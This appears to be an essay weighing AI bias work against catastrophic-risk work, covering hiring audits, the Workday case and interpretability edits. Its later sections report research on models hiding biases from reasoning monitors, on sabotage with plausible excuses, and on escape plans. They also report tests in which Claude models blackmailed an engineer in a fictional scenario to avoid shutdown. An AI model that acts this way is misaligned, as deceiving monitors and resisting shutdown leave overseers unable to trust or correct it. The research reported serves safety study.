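The order lists discrimination by race or sex among the faults it opposes, but it also lists the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a model nearly always draws chief executives as white men, an engineer who corrects this is doing ordinary bias work, but an official could see the correction as the manipulation that the order condemns. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

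The order could also give labs a reason to fix faults that its critics would want fixed. Most of the newer models in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues favoured applicants with Black names. This is racial discrimination, and a federal buyer that ran the same audit would have grounds to complain. But the OMB memo's example of a bias test compares a model's answers to pairs of political prompts, which wouldn't reveal a racial gap in hiring.

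### Whether profit will pay for the work

Lawsuits, bad publicity and lost contracts give a company a reason to do bias work even if its managers don't care about fairness. A safety team can use this to argue for staying out. If these pressures already push the company to pay for bias work, an alignment researcher who switches to it may only be doing what the company would soon have hired someone else to do.

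The argument has some support. Workday says it has a responsible AI programme that tests its products. Trump's order may have encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their tests of political bias. Employers can also put pressure on developers, since an employer who could lose a lawsuit has good reason to ask for test results before buying. Lawyers quoted by Sellers warn employers that they are liable for their software suppliers' mistakes. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves against discrimination claims by pointing to their use of AI.

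A company that cares only about profit will correct a fault only if it expects to lose more by leaving it than by correcting it. Suppose a fault costs job applicants $50 million in total, and there is a 2% chance that anyone will find it and trace it to the developer, who would then have to pay half. The developer's expected payout is $500,000.

$50 million × 0.02 × 0.5 = $500,000

If the correction costs $2 million, making it would leave everyone combined $48 million better off, but the company would lose $1.5 million. These numbers are invented, and with different ones the company could gain from the correction. Its decision depends heavily on the 2%, which is unrelated to how much harm the fault does.

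The fault in Gemini's pictures was almost certain to be discovered, because anybody could see that a picture of a Viking was wrong, and users shared the pictures within hours. Profit gives firms an effective incentive to deal with faults that are this easy to see.

A hiring gap of two percentage points is nearly invisible to each person it affects. An applicant gets a rejection or hears nothing, and never sees how the software treated an identical applicant from another group. The Workday case shows that bias is hard to detect even with lawyers, an expert witness and access to internal data. More than three years after Mobley sued, Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the age collective. The applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data obtained from Workday doesn't include it, and gave no opinion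 on what caused the rejections. Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results from employers who used the disputed features as from employers who didn't. The software may therefore have done no harm, but the matching results also mean that applicants can't tell from their own experience whether a machine screened them.

Audits don't fully solve this. Sellers describes Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out some groups. In an invented example, a tool favours Black applicants by five points for warehouse jobs and White applicants by five points for management jobs. If both kinds of job get the same number of applications, the average gap is zero and the tool passes, although Black applicants are losing the better-paid jobs. A company that buys tests mainly to satisfy customers and regulators has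 little reason to look beyond the average.

Harm spread thinly over many people is also harder to deter through lawsuits. If each lost interview is worth $1,000, hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over it, so the developer faces a serious claim only if applicants can sue together. Workday has asked the judge to break up the collective. If the judge agrees, the 15,000 people would have to bring separate suits, and many of them would presumably give up. Workday would then have much less reason to prevent the same harm.

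The people harmed are often not the customers. A rejected job applicant can't cancel a subscription the way a chatbot user can after a poor answer, because the employer chose the software. The employer may be happy with it because it sorts thousands of CVs overnight. Laws that make employers liable partly fix this by giving them a reason to care about applicants. New York City fines employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation of its law on hiring tools, but the fine deters only those who expect to be caught.

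The profit motive leaves similar gaps in work on bias and on catastrophic risk, which weakens any argument based on only one of them. Companies will pay for alignment work that makes a coding assistant follow instructions, because customers notice when it doesn't. They have much less reason to pay for work on dangers that may never appear. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, even if its model does a hundred times as much damage, and most of the people harmed wouldn't be its customers. If the usual estimates of the stakes are right, the market leaves far more of the work on catastrophic risk unfunded than of the work on bias.

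A safety lead can reasonably expect the company to pay for bias work where users see embarrassing results or a large buyer tests for them. For hiring, lending and medical uses, the lead would need to check, for example by asking whether anyone at the company has recently found and corrected a bias that no customer, journalist or regulator had complained about.

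## Whether bias work also helps prevent catastrophe

In the neglectedness argument, an hour spent on bias counts as an hour lost from work on catastrophic risk. If some bias work also helps prevent a catastrophe, the loss is smaller, and a safety team might have reason to do that work as part of its job.

### Christiano and Casper

In 2022, Paul Christiano warned that inoffensive chatbots could turn people against alignment. His warning relied on a distinction between alignment, a technical problem, and decisions about what a system should do, such as whether a chatbot should write sexual content or give opinions on politics. He left those decisions to developers, customers and lawmakers. Solving alignment would let them carry out whatever they decided.

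Bias work involves both getting a model to do what its developer intends and deciding what the developer should intend. A developer who wants a hiring model to ignore race, but gets one that takes race into account, has an alignment problem. Someone also has to decide whether the model should ignore race or make up for discrimination elsewhere, and alignment research can't settle that question.

Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, called his response a reply rather than an objection. He shared the fear of a backlash, and both men thought trying out alignment methods on existing systems could help prevent a later AI takeover. Casper wanted safety researchers to emphasise such work much more and counted bias among the problems worth their time. One of his reasons, that present harms matter in themselves, doesn't depend on any link to catastrophe. He also argued that work on present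 problems would win allies and produce tools and laws that people could reuse when more is at stake.

He expected work on self-driving cars to produce reusable technical tools, such as ways of detecting unfamiliar situations. His examples for discrimination were legal. Laws would have to define the harm and give victims a remedy, and the resulting bureaucracy could also hinder the release of dangerous systems.

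In Derek Mobley's case against Workday, the judge accepted that a software vendor can count as an employer's agent. That precedent might be of little use to a court deciding who should pay for a cyberattack by an AI agent, because the judge was interpreting employment law and the court would start from different statutes. Besides, lawyers and legislators set such precedents, so the prospect of setting one is a reason for funders to value work on discrimination but gives a safety team little reason to run audits.

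Safety researchers can learn from accidents with deployed systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three problems from the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues with real failures. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. US investigators found that Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did so, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Anyone designing human oversight of AI agents could learn from that. None of the paper's main cases concerns a biased decision, though, so they support studying deployed systems in general rather than bias in particular.

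The argument about allies depends on whom safety researchers need to persuade. Casper had spoken to sympathetic outsiders who felt that the safety community dismissed their concerns, and he thought this dismissiveness caused much more backlash than inoffensive chatbots did. One commenter replied that the people building AI most need persuading, and that they regard most campaigners on near-term harms as "annoying scolds". Nobody in the exchange measured either effect, and both could be real. A safety team can also treat bias researchers with respect without working on bias itself.

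### Critch's scores for fairness research

By 2020, Andrew Critch had spent two years writing about how research could reduce the risk of extinction from AI. That year he gave each of ten research areas two scores out of ten, one for how much it would help with "existential safety", meaning the prevention of harms at least as bad as human extinction, and one for how neglected it was or would become.

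| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch agreed that fairness research was no longer short of people, but he thought it far more helpful than preference learning, in which a system works out what people want. He also ranked fairness research above the much more neglected field of agent foundations, the theory of how agents reason and choose.

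He gave preference learning a low mark, even though it is a central part of alignment. He thought companies would pay for it anyway, since it helps them sell products and advertising. He also thought progress in alignment would let them release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties. He expected the hardest dangers to come from many people and many AI systems interacting, whereas most alignment research concerned one system serving one person.

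Critch's case for fairness research depends on what he called governance demands. These are social and political pressures for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society as a whole, such as being fair or not causing extinction. Legislators seldom require something that looks impossible. If the necessary method is ten years of research away, companies can say that nobody could comply, but that excuse is weaker once researchers have published it. Making fairness requirements practical would also strengthen the idea that governments can regulate AI at all. Critch also hoped that a field concerned with fairness would object to a few developers putting all of humanity at risk without asking.

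The argument that bias work helps prevent catastrophe is weakest where it moves from rules on fairness to rules on catastrophe. A lab that can equalise callback rates across groups of job applicants may still be unable to control a system smarter than its staff. Governments also sometimes regulate a risk before there is a proven method for managing it. The European Union's code of practice has stricter rules on loss of control than on discrimination, even though researchers had much more practice at measuring discrimination. Still, earlier debates about fairness may have made it easier to pass any law on AI.

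Critch called the scores "entirely subjective", and they are one person's judgement from six years ago. He expected his view of preference learning to be unpopular among alignment researchers. He noted that most fairness research hadn't been done with existential safety in mind, and he considered fairness research aimed at "societal-scale safety" to be "quite neglected". A safety team that followed him might study how a powerful system should weigh the interests of millions of people who disagree. His scores give much less support to testing whether a chatbot treats male and female names differently.

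### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

The technical overlap is easier to test than the political one. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers want to monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring works only if the model writes down what influenced it. Researchers can check this with bias tests, in which they change a single detail, see whether the decision changes, and look for that detail in the reasoning.

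In 2023, Turpin and colleagues wrote about unfaithful reasoning, which misrepresents how a model reached its answer. In early experiments on it, researchers planted a biasing cue in the prompt and found that models often didn't mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports the same fault without planted cues. When researchers asked separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X, models sometimes wrote plausible arguments for answering yes to both.

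Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks give a more practical example in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, which tests models on hiring decisions. They gave three commercial models a description of Meta's culture and told them not to discriminate. When the models had to answer only yes or no, they favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking for reasons first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also demanded candidates in the top 10%. The researchers searched the reasoning by keyword and had GPT-4o read it, and neither check found race or gender mentioned as a factor.

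They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11% more often. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's race or gender changed its decision, but its reasoning never acknowledged this.

Karvonen and Marks had to think of race and gender before they could test for them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that step. A language model reads a few applications and suggests details that might influence a decision. For each detail, a language model then writes two versions of an application, one emphasising the detail and one removing or reversing it. The researchers give both versions to the model under test and count how often its decision changes in each direction. If one direction is significantly more common, the detail has an effect.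 They call the bias "unverbalized" if the model cites the detail as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

Adding a sentence that gave a loan applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version of the application and as acceptable in the other. All seven of the 2025 models in the study had at least one bias of this kind. Some were biases people might not have thought to test for, such as a preference for formally written loan applications.

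Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it more open about its biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with a similar model without that training and found the same number of unverbalized biases in loan decisions. Openness varied between developers, however. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%.

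The researchers also instructed a model to apply a bias and hide it. Their method caught 34 of 40 such cases, which is about as close as bias testing comes to catching a scheming model. But that model was following an order to hide the bias and had no aim of its own to protect. The method also needs many similar decisions, because it looks for a statistical difference between them, so it could miss a model that behaves well in every test and acts on a hidden aim once.

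Studying hiring bias may also make monitoring look less effective than it is. A model can reject a CV without working anything out in writing, so it may come up with its stated reasons after deciding. To plan an escape from a data centre, it might have to write down the steps, which a monitor could then read. But some sabotage would be as easy as rejecting a CV. A model helping with safety research could choose slightly poor settings for an experiment and give a respectable reason.

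The strength of the hiring results as evidence about hidden aims depends partly on whether developers tried to remove the bias. If they tried hard, the bias is an example of a fault that survived training and did not appear in the written reasoning. But they may have tolerated a small preference for Black and female candidates because the opposite preference would have caused more trouble. In that case, nothing had pushed the model to hide the bias, and the comparison with hidden aims is weaker.

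### Editing race and gender out of a model

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by editing activations, a method from interpretability research. They began with short artificial scenarios that differed in the race or gender of the person described. At each layer of the model, they averaged the activations for the two groups, giving r₊ and r₋. The difference between these averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u of length 1 along which the model seemed to represent race. They then calculated the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

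b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

While the model reads a real résumé, the method replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the two groups average 4 and 2 along the race direction, so b is 3. Activations at 4.4 and 1.8 both move to 3, and everything at right angles to that direction stays the same. Later steps can then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

Setting the value to zero left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so the researchers used the midpoint instead. Even with the midpoint, the smaller Gemma-3 model lost 3.7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The larger one lost 1.1 points, and two other models lost less than half a point.

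The edit also worked outside the artificial scenarios. It reduced bias on real résumés, and it still worked when the researchers removed names and indicated race only through membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly White one such as Georgetown. This is encouraging evidence for safety teams that hope to find and change other concepts inside a model. But Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on only four models and two racial groups, and didn't compare it with retraining.

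In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described his team's shift towards judging interpretability by testable tasks on today's models. Hiring bias would be a good task of this kind because researchers know which concept the model should ignore, can produce thousands of examples, and can measure both the improvement and the damage. Marks works at Anthropic, so the study also shows that a lab researcher can do useful bias work as a test of interpretability.

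### Problems that both fields study

Researchers seldom make such connections explicitly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from two AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. They used a language model to rate how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and whether it combined the concerns of both. The model classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 59 counted as "critical bridging", which means looking for common problems while being open about disagreements.

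Those counts are approximate. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and their scores initially agreed modestly with the model's, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed titles and abstracts and found many problems that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study. Researchers in both fields try to explain how models reach decisions, prevent malicious use, learn what people value, and understand what happens when the data changes after training. They often want the answers for different reasons. For example, an ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected applicant can act on, while a safety researcher may want one that helps monitor and control the model.

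People who favour joint work consider the validity of tests the largest opportunity for it. The hiring experiments support this view, since models that passed simple bias tests failed more realistic ones. Tests for scheming have a similar weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Learning how to make hiring tests realistic could also improve tests for scheming.

Research on a topic that both fields share may still serve only one of them. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness against attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also list unfaithful reasoning among the concerns found mostly in safety research, even though some of its clearest examples come from hiring decisions.

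Safeguards can also conflict. Earlier research found that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased models against marginalised groups. A safety team that develops such methods would need to test for this bias, if only to know what its own safeguards do.

### Whether fixes carry over

The strongest argument against the overlap is that a fix for stereotypes may do nothing about a model that conceals its aims. Karvonen and Marks could find the race direction because they had text labelled by race, but nobody has a labelled collection of genuine hidden aims from a frontier model. Researchers could look for a direction that separates honest statements from dishonest ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, warn that such a method might detect negation instead of truthfulness. Researchers also have no check for hidden aims as simple as comparing interview rates,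 which they can use to check the result for race.

Anthropic has tested how far the effects of training carry over to other situations. Some of its Claude 4 models would blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. Across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics, and to about 1% with a larger set of those examples.

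Yet training on situations like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers had better results with conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This training produced the same improvement as the larger set with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an audit.

Training a model to treat matched CVs alike resembles the less successful approach. It might make hiring decisions fairer, and Kutasov and colleagues accept that direct training is sensible for some narrow faults, such as vulnerability to a particular trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. But their results give little reason to expect that it would also make the model less likely to deceive its developers. It could also make the hiring test less informative, because a good score would no longer be much evidence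 of how the model behaves in situations outside the training.

The broader training could help with bias, but the three temptation tests didn't measure discrimination. A lab could test this by running a hiring audit before and after the training, keeping the audit out of the training data. The result isn't obvious, since a model may explain fairness well and still favour certain names.

Narrow training had the same limit in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released. Anthropic trained it on situations like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike that training. A correction aimed at stereotypes has even less in common with hidden aims, so it is even less likely to change them. Bias work therefore seems more useful to a safety team for testing methods than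 for producing fixes.

### Bias tasks a safety team could justify

Bias work is more valuable if it also helps prevent catastrophe, but it may still not be the best use of a safety researcher's time. Suppose an hour of alignment work is worth 10 units and an hour of bias work is worth 1 unit for its effect on bias. If the bias work also achieves a fraction f of what the alignment work would, its total value is 1 + 10f. Moving the hour from alignment to bias then loses 9 units if f is 0, 4 units if f is 0.5, and nothing once f reaches 0.9. Someone who accepts the tenfold difference should therefore choose only bias tasks that are nearly as useful for preventing catastrophe as the best alternative. If the hour of bias work were worth 5 units for its effect on bias, f would have to reach only 0.5 for the move to lose nothing.

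Some tasks could plausibly meet the stricter standard, because they are alignment experiments that happen to use bias as their material.

| Bias task | What it could tell a safety team | Justified by the team's own goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Change one detail in many applications and look for it in the written reasoning | When monitors can trust that reasoning | Yes |
| Edit race or gender out of a model and measure the side effects | Whether an interpretability method works on new data | Yes |
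| Run a hiring audit before and after broad alignment training | Whether the training carries over | Yes |
| Check whether the team's safeguards work worse for some groups | What damage the safeguards do | Yes |
| Repeat the same names test on every new model | Little, once the method is familiar | No |
| Extend an audit to more languages, groups and job adverts | Little about hidden aims | Rarely |
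| Estimate from private chats how often users meet stereotypes | Almost nothing about catastrophe | No |

The bias tasks that don't help prevent catastrophe are those that measure how many people a company's product treats unfairly and whether the problem is getting worse. These tasks need a different justification, such as the company's responsibility for its own product, and a team other than the AI safety team can do them.

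Even for the tasks that pass, a safety team may lose interest early. Once the team knows that an edit works on real résumés and how much the edit reduces the model's general ability, it has learned most of what it needs to know about the method. Somebody still has to build the edit into the product, extend it to other groups, and check that it keeps working when customers change their prompts.
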